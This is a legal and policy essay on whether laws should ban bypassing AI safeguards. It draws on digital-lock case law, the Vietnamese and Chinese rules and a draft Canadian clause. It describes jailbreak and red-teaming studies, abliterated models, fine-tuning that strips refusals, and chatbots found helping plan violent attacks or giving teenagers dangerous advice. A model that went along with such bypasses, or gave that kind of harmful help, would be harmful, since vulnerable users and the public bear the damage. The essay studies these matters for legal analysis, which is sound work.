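According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), the law is already straightforward when a user jailbreaks a model and then intentionally commits a crime, because the user is liable for that crime. A ban on bypassing safeguards would extend liability to cases where no other crime has happened yet, or where prosecutors can't prove one. Where misuse of AI could kill many people, the law would be most useful before the harm occurs, because punishing the culprit afterwards would not help the victims.

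In a closed session in April 2026, the US House Committee on Homeland Security let members try AI models with and without their safeguards. AI Law Wiki (2026), citing Politico, reports that researchers showed how attackers could get instructions for bombs, terrorist attacks and cyberattacks from the unrestricted models. One congressman said the models had answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. The session is weak evidence of how much an attacker would gain, because a fluent answer can be wrong or no better than an encyclopaedia. It is better evidence that people can remove safeguards.

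Closing accounts does little to stop determined users. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that about 24,000 fake accounts had exchanged 16 million messages with its model Claude, apparently to collect training data for a rival model, according to Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026). Whoever ran the accounts could lose hundreds of them and still continue. Each account averaged about 670 messages, which might not look unusual for a busy customer.

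Safeguards do not have to be perfect to deserve legal support. People break digital locks all the time, and bans on breaking them exist because the locks fail. Courts have backed weak barriers outside copyright too. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes the Bidder's Edge case, in which an auction site's technical measures failed to keep out an automated program, and the court ordered the program's owner to stop.

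A ban would probably deter curious people more than determined ones, and a government-backed group abroad would ignore it. It might have the most effect on sellers of bypass tools, who are easier to find because they need customers. Existing law covers people who use stolen API keys, as Microsoft accused Storm-2139 of doing. But someone who sold only bypass software, to customers using their own legitimate accounts, might break no existing law, and this is probably the clearest gap a ban could fill.

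### What lawmakers have banned so far

Vietnam's National Assembly has come closest to a general ban. Article 7 of its *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) forbids "obstructing, disabling, or falsifying" the mechanisms for human supervision, intervention and control that the law requires, and it forbids erasing mandatory labels. These bans have applied since 1 March 2026, according to LuatVietnam's *06 prohibited acts in artificial intelligence activities from March 1, 2026*.

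The Vietnamese ban probably doesn't cover ordinary jailbreaking. It seems to be about people's ability to step in and stop a system, whereas a filter or a trained refusal works without anyone stepping in. But users of high-risk systems have a separate, more loosely worded duty to follow safety measures and not to intervene "illegally to change system features", which a prosecutor might stretch to cover jailbreaking. The law has no exception for independent testers. It forbids "abusing" research and testing to break other laws, which suggests that honest research is acceptable but does not protect it.

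Article 10 of China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) forbids anyone to "maliciously" delete, alter, fabricate or conceal the labels on AI-generated content, or to supply tools or services for doing so. The measures don't define malice. They allow a user to get content without a visible label by asking the provider, which must explain the user's duties and keep records for at least six months.

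A bill in the US Senate, the *Content Origin Protection and Integrity from Edited and Deepfaked Media Act* (2025), is more careful. A person who knowingly removed data about where an image or text came from would break the law only if they did it to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice. A researcher who removed the data to test how well it survived would therefore need no exception. Large platforms would face a flat ban, so the bill gives them an exception for research into their own security. The bill thus uses both methods that Canada's Parliament debated in 2012, a ban limited by purpose and a flat ban with exceptions.

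| Measure | Status | What it forbids | Is a further wrong required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam's AI law | In force since March 2026 | Disabling required means of human control; erasing mandatory labels | No |
| China's labelling measures | In force since September 2025 | Removing or faking AI labels; supplying tools for it | Malice, which is undefined |
| US Senate bill on content origin | Introduced in April 2025 | Removing data about the origin of content | Yes for individuals, no for large platforms |

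Other proposals would punish the companies that make chatbots. In March 2026 Britain's House of Lords approved amendments that would make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). Florida's attorney general has proposed criminal sanctions when a chatbot commits or facilitates a crime (WFTV's *Florida AG Uthmeier proposes criminal sanctions for AI chatbots*).

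Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, argue that policy works better the more precisely it identifies the harm and the actor best placed to prevent it. For a hosted model, that actor is usually the provider, which can see suspicious messages and repair a weak filter. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* points out that a developer can cite jailbreaking to argue that it did not intend the resulting crime. Banning users from bypassing safeguards could strengthen that argument and so weaken the pressure on developers to improve them.

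### A market or the public

A digital lock protects a copyright owner's market. If someone breaks the lock on a film and shares it, the owner loses sales. An AI safeguard meant to block help with biological weapons protects people who may never have used the model. This difference favours a stricter law for safeguards, because a legislature can reasonably accept more inconvenience to prevent deaths than to prevent lost sales.

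The central test in lock law is less suitable for AI safeguards. Canada's ban on breaking access controls depends on whether the copyright owner authorised the act, which makes sense when the owner is the one who stands to lose. An AI provider is unlikely to be the victim of a biological attack, and whether it gives permission does not determine whether an experiment is dangerous.

Safeguards also serve many lesser interests. A company may train a chatbot not to swear, discuss a competitor's products or write fiction about a living politician. If a ban justified by the danger of weapons covered every safeguard, it would also protect a company's taste and reputation. A legislature could avoid this by listing the harms it wanted to prevent and protecting only the safeguards against them. Digital-lock law has never needed such a list, because every lock protects the same kind of interest.

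### A boundary that users can't see

A student who doesn't have the password to an e-book knows she is locked out. Users get much less warning from AI safeguards, because a filter estimates how likely a message is to be harmful, and a model trained to refuse may reject a question in one conversation and answer it in another.

Suppose a pharmacist asks a chatbot which common medicines are deadly in combination, and it refuses. She adds that she is checking a patient's prescriptions, and it answers. Changing her request got her the output that the safeguard first withheld, but most people would say she had only explained herself. If she had lied about her job, some would call it jailbreaking, although the words and the answer would be the same. A ban would need to distinguish these two cases, and a test based only on what the safeguard did could not do that.

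Many people have lawful reasons to try again after a refusal. *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* (Maldonado, 2026) cites recent research in which commercial models refused up to 98 percent of questions relevant to military operations. That is the worst result for a specialised group of users, and ordinary customers are refused far less often. Anthropic reported in early 2025 that new filters against dangerous weapons questions had raised refusals in a sample of real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In an automated test, the same filters stopped more than 95 percent of jailbreaking attempts.

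Even a rate that low can affect more lawful users than dangerous ones. As an illustration, suppose a service receives a million requests a day, and one in a thousand seeks dangerous help. Suppose also that its filter blocks 95 percent of the dangerous requests and 0.38 percent of the others:

- dangerous requests blocked: 1,000 × 95% = 950;
- lawful requests blocked: 999,000 × 0.38% = about 3,796.

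Four out of five blocked requests would be lawful. People with dangerous aims are presumably more persistent, but even if all of them tried again and only a quarter of the lawful users did, about half of those trying again would be lawful users. This result depends heavily on the invented figure of one dangerous request in a thousand. If dangerous requests were ten times as common, most of the blocked requests would be dangerous. On a general-purpose chatbot, dangerous requests are probably rarer than one in a thousand, which would make the lawful share even larger.

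The provider can also change the boundary at any time. It may retrain a model overnight and, without any announcement, forbid a question that was acceptable the day before. Maldonado similarly objects to basing federal sanctions on terms of service because they are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and forbid much that poses little security risk. Safeguards are an even less suitable basis for penalties because users can read the terms but not the safeguards.

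Lock law also enforces private decisions, since a publisher chooses which books to lock, but the publisher controls access only to its own works. An AI company that restricts a general-purpose model decides which subjects its users can discuss with it, and a ban would enforce that decision with state penalties. *The Law of Stop* points out that having a technical barrier doesn't by itself give a company the legal right to use it.

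The Asian laws partly avoid this problem. China requires labels and Vietnam requires control mechanisms, and both states publish these requirements, so people can look up what they must not remove. A ban on bypassing safeguards could likewise cover only those that a regulator had approved for a stated danger. Approval would be slow and companies change their filters often, so the regulator would probably have to approve a safeguard's purpose and leave its design to the company.

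### What one bypass does

Once one person breaks the lock on a film, millions of others can copy the whole film without breaking anything. Bypassing an AI safeguard usually produces one answer to one question, and a person may still need materials, skill and a willingness to act to do harm with it. The provider of a hosted model can also repair the safeguard, whereas a film company can't relock discs it has already sold.

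Some output, such as a sexual image of a real person who did not consent, does harm as soon as it is made or shared. A ban aimed at such images would be easy to justify, but it could forbid making them, whether or not the model had a safeguard. A single answer is less complete than an unlocked film, but the worst possible outcome of bypassing a safeguard is far worse than that of breaking a digital lock. Comparing safeguards to locks therefore makes a few bypasses seem less dangerous than they are and nearly all the others seem more dangerous.

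A successful bypass method can spread like an unlocked film, which is the best argument for borrowing the tool ban. But the provider can fix the weakness only after someone finds the method and the provider learns about it. A tool ban that stopped testers from sharing methods with one another would also slow repairs.

Open-weight models lack this remedy, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. The unrestricted models at the House demonstration were "abliterated", meaning that somebody had disabled their ability to refuse. People can run such models at home with no provider watching, so an ordinary ban on bypassing safeguards would be almost impossible to enforce. Canada has the same difficulty with people who unlock films at home, and in practice its law works mostly through lawsuits against suppliers.

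A legislature could similarly target people who publish altered models, but China's experience suggests that enforcement would be hard. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) found "a thriving ecosystem" of tools and techniques for removing labels nearly ten months after the ban took effect, in a country with extensive control over the internet. Some providers were selling output without watermarks as a premium service. Removing a label is easier and less alarming than helping to build a weapon, so the police might try harder to enforce a ban on altered models. But university laboratories and companies would obey it first, and they include the people who test these models and defend against attacks.

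### Garage doors and game bots

American appeals courts have disagreed about whether bypassing a digital lock is unlawful when the person does nothing else wrong. The same question arises for AI safeguards.

The Chamberlain Group made garage door openers that used changing codes. Skylink sold a universal remote that could open the same doors, and Chamberlain sued it for supplying a circumvention tool. The opener contained copyrighted software, but homeowners used Skylink's remote only to get into their own garages. In 2004 the Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, ruled for Skylink, holding that a copyright owner must show "a reasonable relationship" between the circumvention and a right that copyright law protects (quoted in Patently-O, 2004). The court thought that protecting access regardless of copyright would have "both absurd and disastrous" consequences (quoted in Stanford CIS, 2004).

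Six years later, the Ninth Circuit's *MDY Industries v. Blizzard Entertainment* (2010) dealt with something more like an AI service. Blizzard runs World of Warcraft, an online game in which players advance through levels. MDY sold Glider, a program that played the early levels for them. Blizzard introduced Warden, software to detect such programs and keep their users off its servers, and used it to ban most Glider users. MDY then changed Glider, and Warden caught it only occasionally. By September 2008 MDY had sold 120,000 licences and taken in $3.5 million.

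Glider didn't copy the game or help anyone avoid the subscription fee. Blizzard's terms forbade such programs, but the court held that this was an ordinary contractual promise, so players who broke it had not infringed copyright. The court threw out the infringement findings against MDY but still held it liable under section 1201 for supplying a tool to get past Warden. According to Internet and Technology Law, the court refused to follow Chamberlain and held that the ban on breaking access controls created a new right that did not depend on infringement.

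The Ninth Circuit's reading is closer to the statute's text, whose ban on breaking access controls does not mention infringement. The Federal Circuit's reading, in Chamberlain, produces more sensible results. Canada's statute has similar wording, so a Canadian court that followed the text would probably agree with the Ninth Circuit. However, Justice Roy's non-binding reasons in the Blacklock's case are much closer to Chamberlain.

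The Blizzard case also casts some doubt on the US Copyright Office's view that AI safeguards are probably not access controls. Blizzard's Warden software checked people who already had valid accounts and excluded those who broke the rules, much as an AI provider's monitoring software does. The court held that Warden controlled access to the game's "dynamic non-literal elements", roughly the experience of playing it on Blizzard's servers. An AI company could argue that its filters control access to the experience of using its model, but it would have to show that this experience was a copyrighted work. That is easier to show for a game with drawn landscapes and characters than for a chat window. Even so, the decision came from the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California, where several leading AI companies are based.

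*Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) observes that section 1201 matters most when circumvention enables a use that copyright law allows. Similarly, if a ban on bypassing AI safeguards required no further wrong, it would most affect people who had done nothing else illegal.

One answer is that for grave harms, the law would act too late if it waited for the further wrong. A legislature could deal with this without a flat ban by making it illegal to bypass a safeguard with intent to cause serious harm or help someone else cause it. This would work like Chamberlain's link to copyright infringement, with serious harm in place of infringement. Prosecutors would have to prove intent and would sometimes fail, but they often prove it in other cases from messages, purchases and preparations. A person planning an attack is likely to leave more evidence than a few questions to a chatbot.

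### Distillation and the use of a ban against competitors

Chamberlain was also a dispute between competitors, as was a case the Sixth Circuit decided the same year. In that case, the printer maker Lexmark tried to use section 1201 against a company whose chips let other firms' cartridges work in Lexmark's printers. The Congressional Research Service's *Anticircumvention under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and Reverse Engineering* describes the worry behind both cases that companies would use access controls to dominate the markets for compatible products. Lexmark lost its preliminary injunction on appeal, but a small competitor might have given up before then.

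In AI, the equivalent dispute is about distillation, training one model on another's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but it is controversial when a competitor does it without permission. Anthropic has complained about fake accounts, and Huxiu reports that OpenAI accused people at the Chinese company DeepSeek of developing ways round its access restrictions to collect output for their own models.

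In April 2026 Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also involve getting round "technical, contractual, or other access controls" or similar restrictions, using fraudulent or unauthorised credentials, or breaking terms that forbid training on the model's output. The government would publish a list of foreign offenders and could block their property in the United States or restrict exports to them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

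The bill as introduced treats a contract as an access control, which it normally is not. This would let an American company decide, in its terms of service, which foreign conduct could lead to sanctions. The bill is also broader than its stated aim of stopping foreign adversaries, because an "entity of concern" includes anyone based in China or Russia and any other foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack. On a literal reading, a university laboratory in Montreal would be an entity of concern if it breached an American company's terms by using its model's answers to train a small program that detects hate speech. The US government is unlikely to sanction the laboratory, but the university's lawyers might still tell it to stop.

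Maldonado supports the bill but wants Congress to narrow it to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and to add safe harbours for academic research and security testing. This seems right, because the narrower bill would still cover the 24,000 fake accounts but not the Montreal laboratory, which used its own name. She wants a law partly because a distilled model may copy the original's abilities without its safeguards, which is a real safety concern.

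Safety is hard to separate from commercial advantage. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Anthropic restricted users' ability to modify a conversation's history in October 2026, partly to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning. The restriction stops a model from giving output that its developer has disallowed, so it is a safeguard in the ordinary sense. A general ban on bypassing safeguards would protect it along with the filters for biological weapons, and a company could sue under the ban even if the start-up it sued had endangered nobody.

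Another option for Congress is an October proposal for federal guidance on defending models against distillation, reported in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026). Better detection would help companies against competitors in countries where American courts have little power, without making anyone's research a crime. Zhou reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese open-weight model company on its export blacklist over distillation.

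### When the bypass is a sentence

A ban would also have to survive free-speech challenges. The leading American challenge to section 1201 is *Green v. Department of Justice*. Matthew Green, a computer security professor, wanted to publish a book that included code for getting past security measures. Andrew Huang, an engineer, wanted to sell a device for editing encrypted video, along with its code. They sued in 2016, arguing that section 1201 violated the First Amendment.

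Green and Huang lost twice in the federal appeals court in Washington. In 2022 the court refused to protect Huang while the case continued. It accepted that computer code can be speech, but applied a less demanding test because it held that the statute was aimed at what the code does rather than what it communicates. The government had conceded that publishing Green's book would not break the law. In 2024 the court rejected the broader argument that the statute was invalid on its face, because the two men had not shown that it restricted a substantial amount of protected speech compared with its many legitimate uses.

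The reasoning about code is hard to apply to chatbots. A decryption program unlocks a disc whatever its author was trying to say, but a message to a chatbot usually works because of what it means. A ban might also apply only to messages on subjects the provider had restricted, and American courts are normally very suspicious of laws that single out speech by subject.

The government could reply that typing a request into a machine is closer to operating it than to addressing an audience, and that asking for help with a crime has never had much protection. Those arguments seem fairly strong against someone who intends serious harm, and weaker against someone who only wants to know whether a chatbot will insult her religion. They are weakest in defence of a ban on publishing the messages that got past a safeguard, since a researcher who prints them in a paper is plainly speaking to other people.

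Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects nearly any non-violent attempt to convey meaning, so a ban would probably limit freedom of expression there too. To justify the limit, the government would have to show, among other things, that the ban restricted expression no more than was reasonably necessary. A flat ban without a research exception would have trouble meeting that requirement, because Parliament could easily have limited the ban to people who intend to cause harm.

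### Which federal power could support a Canadian ban

The Canadian Parliament can pass laws only on subjects that the constitution assigns to it. Copyright is one of them, and it supports the present ban on bypassing digital locks. It would be a poor basis for a ban on bypassing AI safeguards, because an AI's refusal to help make a weapon has nothing to do with authors' rights. Contracts and most private disputes belong to the provinces.

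The power over criminal law fits best. A criminal law needs a prohibition, a penalty and a proper purpose, such as protecting public safety, health or morality. The courts interpret this power broadly. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld, by five votes to four, a federal law that stopped companies from demanding genetic tests as a condition of a contract. The law affected contracts and insurance, which are normally provincial matters, but the majority accepted that it was aimed at real threats to people's health, privacy and equality.

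A ban on bypassing safeguards against mass-casualty weapons would have a stronger claim than that, because protecting life is clearly a purpose of criminal law. The claim would be weaker if the ban covered every safeguard, because some seem to have nothing to do with public safety, such as those that stop a company's chatbot from recommending a competitor's products. In that case, a court might conclude that Parliament was really enforcing terms of service.

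If Parliament instead let companies sue, as it did with locks, the constitutional risk would be greater. In *MacDonald v. Vapor Canada* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a federal provision that let businesses sue over dishonest commercial practices in general. It found the provision was not sufficiently connected to trademarks, patents or any wider system of federal regulation. A free-standing right to sue people who jailbreak a chatbot would look rather similar to that provision.

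The federal power over trade gives some support for a private right to sue. Since 1989 the Supreme Court has upheld private lawsuits under competition law because they form part of a national scheme that a regulator oversees and that the provinces could not run on their own. If Parliament created a national system for regulating AI companies, it could perhaps include a right to sue over attacks on the safeguards the system required. Parliament also has a residual power over matters of national concern, but the courts apply it cautiously because it takes authority away from the provinces. A criminal offence limited to grave dangers would need neither power.

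## A draft ban applied to seven uses of AI systems

The effects of a ban on bypassing AI safeguards would depend heavily on its wording. The clause below is hypothetical. It copies the structure of section 41.1 of Canada's Copyright Act, but replaces the digital lock with a safeguard and the copyright owner's authority with the AI developer's.

### The model clause

> *This draft is for illustration only.*
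>
> (1) A "safeguard" is any effective technology that, in its ordinary operation, stops an AI system from giving output its developer has disallowed. To "circumvent" a safeguard is to avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate or impair it without the developer's authority.
>
> (2) No person shall:
>
> (a) circumvent a safeguard;
>
> (b) provide a service for circumventing safeguards; or
>
> (c) make, import, distribute or provide technology for circumventing safeguards.
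>
> (3) Paragraphs (2)(b) and (c) apply if circumvention is the main purpose of the service or technology, if it has no other commercially significant use, or if the supplier markets it for circumvention.
>
> (4) A developer may sue anyone who circumvents its safeguard, and any supplier whose service or technology has circumvented that safeguard or could do so. The developer may not claim statutory damages from an individual who contravened paragraph (2)(a) only for private purposes. A court may reduce the damages of a defendant who had no reason to know that the conduct was unlawful.

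The clause is stricter than Canada's digital-lock law in one respect. That law forbids people to break access controls but lets them defeat locks that only restrict copying. Most AI safeguards resemble copy controls, because the user already has access to the system and the safeguard limits what she can get out of it. A faithful copy of the law might therefore ban only bypass services and tools. The clause also bans the bypassing itself, since otherwise it would not cover a person who jailbreaks a model for his own use.

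The word "effective" would cause disputes. In the Blacklock's case, Justice Roy took it to mean that a lock produces its intended result with some certainty. On that reading, a user who got past a filter at the first attempt could argue that the filter was not effective. A researcher who needed 10,000 attempts could not, so the ban would apply most clearly to the most patient testers. The Nintendo court read the word more loosely, and a developer would argue for that reading.

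### Four versions of the ban

The clause could become law as it stands or with changes that Canadian legislators have already tried or debated for digital locks.

- **Plain copy.** The clause as written.
- **Intent version.** Circumvention counts only if the person intends to commit a further wrong, such as a crime or copyright infringement, or to help someone else commit one. Breaking the developer's own terms of service is not a further wrong, because otherwise almost every bypass would qualify.
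- **Research version.** The plain copy with two exceptions. Anyone with lawful access to a system may circumvent its safeguards to study them, if the study is impractical otherwise and she has informed the developer. She may share her tools only with collaborators. A separate exception covers security testing with the consent of whoever owns or administers the computer system, and protects the tester's suppliers too. As in Canada, a person loses either exception by infringing copyright or breaking another statute.
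- **Licence version.** The plain copy, except that a regulator licenses testers, who may circumvent safeguards for themselves or for clients. Suppliers may sell tools to licence holders.

The licence version of the ban follows Elizabeth May's 2012 idea of a "qualified person" who breaks digital locks for others. Similar wording, reproduced by MyParliament, also required that person to tell the client that the work was for non-infringing uses only. A licensed AI tester could give a similar warning about test results.

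All four versions keep the rule that a developer can authorise a bypass of its own safeguards.

### What outside testers have found

An academic might want to know how often chatbots give harmful answers to people in distress. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested deployed chatbots with simulated users who said they were in crisis. The rate of what the study calls high-intensity harm was 8 to 12 percent for Claude and 10 to 23 percent for GPT-5.5, although both asked directly about suicidal intent in their first reply. Gemini once described a simulated user's wish to die as a "desire for peace" and suggested distractions. Many of the harmful answers were warm, so a test that checked only whether a chatbot sounded kind would have missed them.

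A study like this can record what happens when an ordinary conversation goes wrong, so it doesn't have to defeat a filter. But running thousands of conversations is harder. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on health chatbots, lists rate limits, bot detection and traffic filtering among the obstacles, and finds that researchers have no reliable way to get permission. Testing through companies' interface for programmers is easier, but it can miss safety measures that exist only in the consumer product. A developer could argue that its bot detection is a safeguard because it stops people from extracting disallowed output in bulk. On that argument, even an academic who asked only ordinary questions might break the plain copy.

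In a similar investigation, published on 11 March 2026, CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a watchdog group, tested whether ten chatbots would help plan violent attacks. According to International Business Times UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, the testers used accounts for 13-year-olds in the United States and Ireland and collected more than 700 responses. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI 97 percent of the time, while Claude discouraged the attack in 76 percent of its responses.

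CCDH researchers had tested ChatGPT in 2025 by posing as vulnerable teenagers. The group classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025). The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found detailed plans for drug use, extreme dieting and self-injury, usually preceded by a warning.

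Posing as a child doesn't obviously bypass anything, since a company should treat a younger user more cautiously. The messages in the CNN test also contained clues that the user meant harm. If a chatbot answers such a message at once, there was no working safeguard to bypass. The plain copy would therefore have the odd effect of letting reporters who compare products freely show that Perplexity helped every time, while they might break the law by pressing Claude after it refused. The Independent reported that the CCDH's chief executive said of its 2025 test, "We wanted to test the guardrails," and a developer's lawyer would certainly quote that against the CCDH.

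A third group of testers changes the model itself. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) used 81 test books to examine three models, including the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1. The models refuse to recite long passages of copyrighted books when asked directly, but after fine-tuning they reproduced passages from books word for word. Earlier research had found that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, so a hospital researcher who trains an open-weight model on medical notes could impair its safeguards without noticing.

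Companies also pay for tests of their AI systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes legal protection for evaluators who work inside a developer, as long as they test within an agreed scope and report through an agreed process. The paper acknowledges that negotiating these terms could make evaluations slower to arrange and more expensive.

Two of the remaining uses are invented examples. In the first, a firm sells banks a set of 2,000 test messages for checking their customer chatbots before launch. In the second, a nurse who is about to give a drug asks a chatbot what dose would be dangerous, is refused, and rewords her question. A novelist whose murder scene triggers the same refusal would also reword the request.

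### The New York Times and the charge of hacking

Copyright owners test whether models have memorised protected works. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) found that researchers could extract long parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models. The New York Times is the best-known owner to run such a test, and the company whose model it tested accused it of hacking.

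The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Exhibit J to its complaint contained 100 examples in which GPT-4 had apparently produced several paragraphs of Times articles. Two months later, OpenAI (2024) told the court in a brief that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It said the person had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the examples, and had exploited a bug and used deceptive messages that broke OpenAI's terms of use. But OpenAI did not accuse the Times of breaking any anti-hacking law, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024).

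The New York Times called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false" in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants’ Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The newspaper said it had needed to test the models because OpenAI does not disclose what it trains them on.

In March 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to let it question the consultant who had worked on Exhibit J and to order the Times to hand over the messages and outputs behind it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, a page the company keeps updating, still describes the testing as "a clear misuse of our products". The request for the messages seems reasonable, because if it took tens of thousands of attempts to get 100 examples, a court needs to know about the failures as well.

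Both sides have since run much larger tests. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the company's account of the results.

| Who ran the test | What they did | What they found, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | Searched 20 million real ChatGPT conversations | 24 cases of word-for-word copying |
| OpenAI's expert | Collected over 68,000 outputs about 710 randomly chosen works | No copying |
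| OpenAI's expert | Sent over 9,400 adversarial messages about 19 works | On average, 2.3 percent of each work's content |
| Experts for three groups of publishers | Sent over 250 million messages, some to non-public models | Parts of under 2.6 percent of the works; on average, under 4.4 percent of each of those |

OpenAI uses these figures to argue that copying is very rare. The publishers can reply that even a small percentage is a lot of articles. They assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026), and 2.6 percent of that would be about 280,000.

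The figures also show that OpenAI's own defence depends partly on adversarial testing. Under the plain copy, OpenAI could authorise its expert's tests, but the Times would have needed OpenAI's permission to gather evidence against OpenAI. A court can order a company to give the other side access to its models during a lawsuit, but that would have come too late for Exhibit J, because the Times ran its first tests to find out whether it had a case. The plain copy would also have let OpenAI respond to the copyright claim by suing the Times over the tests.

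It was reasonable for the Times to check what the models would reproduce, even if Judge Stein finds that OpenAI's training was fair use. All three parties asked in September 2026 for a ruling before any trial, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). Judge Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November. He had not yet ruled on fair use five days later, when Hendrix (2026) described the briefs in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

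### Results for the seven uses

| Use | Plain copy | Intent version | Research version | Licence version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic measuring harmful answers | Unlawful if she gets past a safeguard | Lawful | Lawful if she informs the developer | Lawful with a licence |
| Journalist checking advice to teenagers | Unlawful if he gets past a safeguard | Lawful | Uncertain, and he must inform the developer | Lawful through a licensed tester |
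| Firm sharing a test set with clients | Probably unlawful | Lawful unless it means to help wrongdoers | Depends on who controls the system each client tests | Lawful if the clients hold licences |
| Researcher whose fine-tuning weakens refusals | Unlawful, even by accident, unless the developer's terms allow it | Lawful | Lawful if she is studying safeguards, but not if it was an accident | Lawful with a licence |
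| Nurse or novelist rewording a refused question | Probably unlawful | Lawful | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |
| Copyright owner testing for its own works | Unlawful if it gets past a safeguard | Lawful | Uncertain, and it must warn the company it may sue | Lawful through a licensed tester |
| Tester hired by the developer | Lawful within the agreed scope | Lawful | Lawful within the agreed scope | Lawful within the agreed scope |

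Every version allows the hired tester to run the tests her contract covers, because she has the developer's authority. If she runs a test outside the contract, the plain copy makes it unlawful circumvention, even if the test harms nobody. The intent version would leave the dispute to contract law.

The nurse fares worst under the draft ban. Rewording a question to escape a refusal probably counts as circumvention under the Nintendo court's broad reading of "avoid". She acted at work, so the rule protecting people with private purposes may not help her, and it may not help a novelist who sells his books either. Neither can easily plead ignorance, because both could tell from the refusal that the system had disallowed the question. A developer is unlikely to sue a nurse, but a hospital's lawyers might tell its staff never to rephrase a refused question, and some staff would then go without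 answers they needed.

Exceptions for researchers and licences for testers wouldn't help the nurse, because she isn't testing anything. A legislature could add an exception for people who correct a mistaken refusal, but it would have to say which refusals are mistaken, and developers disagree about what their models should refuse. The intent version avoids this problem because the nurse intends no further wrong.

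The fine-tuning researcher may have a defence even under the plain copy. If the developer released its model on terms that let anyone modify it, those terms may count as authority to impair the safeguards. But a developer could forbid this in its terms, so the same experiment could be legal on one open-weight model and illegal on another. A researcher who compared ten models would need to read the terms for each.

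The intent version does not fully protect testers either. Creating some output, such as sexual images of children, is a crime whatever the reason, so a tester who deliberately produced it would intend a further wrong. Britain's plan for authorised testing addresses this problem. Copyright raises a milder version of it. An academic who extracts a whole novel from a model intends to copy the novel, and if a court decided that this wasn't fair dealing, she would have broken the ban as well as infringed copyright. A publisher that tests for its own books does not face this risk.

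### Sharing and publishing test messages

Paragraph (c) of the clause forbids distributing technology for circumvention, but it is unclear whether a sentence counts as technology. A program that breaks a digital lock, such as one that decrypts a film, is usually easy to distinguish from a book that explains how encryption works, but a sentence printed in a research paper may itself get past a chatbot's filter.

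Courts would have to decide whether text counts as technology, and either answer would cause problems. If it does not, the tool ban would miss many of the bypass methods that people exchange. If it does, a paper with an appendix of successful test messages would break the ban, because the main purpose of those messages was circumvention. A researcher could publish her harm rates without the messages, and for dangerous subjects she probably should, but other researchers would then have trouble checking her work. OpenAI's request for the messages behind Exhibit J shows why such checking matters.

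The research version would not solve this, because it copies Canada's rule on collaborators. A professor could send her test messages to a co-author but not to a journal's reviewers, unless a court counted the reviewers as collaborators. She also could not put the messages online for other universities to use. This rule makes some sense for a decryption program, which works on every copy of a film that uses the same lock, but less for test messages, which stop working once developers repair the weakness.

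Whether the firm could lawfully sell its 2,000 test messages would depend on the customer. Suppose one bank runs an open-weight model on its own computers. It administers the system, so it can consent to a security test, and the exception protects the firm that supplies the messages. A second bank rents a hosted model. It can consent to tests of its own filters, but only the provider can consent to tests of the model's, so selling this bank the same messages could be unlawful. The exception also requires security to be the sole purpose, so a test for racist answers might not qualify even at the first bank.

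Without an exception, the firm's possible losses are large compared with its business. Under subsection (4), a developer can sue if the messages "could" circumvent its safeguard, even if no one has used them. If the set worked on models from eight developers, all eight could sue. A firm with a few dozen customers would probably withdraw the product after the first lawyer's letter.

The firm would fare better under the licence version than under the research version, because it could sell to any licence holder without asking which system the customer meant to test. But each bank would need a licence or a licensed contractor, and the firm could not sell the messages to the general public.

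In the intent version, the firm and the professor are both safe unless they are trying to help wrongdoers. A criminal supplier could copy their language and label its product "for research only", so a court would have to look past the label, as the Nintendo court did. Advertisements, complaints and messages from customers could be evidence of what the supplier knew, but some suppliers would escape the ban for lack of such evidence.

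### Tests the developer does not want

A ban that depends on the developer's authority gives the developer the most control over tests that might embarrass it. Many companies already have some of this control because their terms of service often prohibit safety research, which threatens independent researchers with bans from their services, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Under the plain copy, companies could also threaten to sue these researchers.

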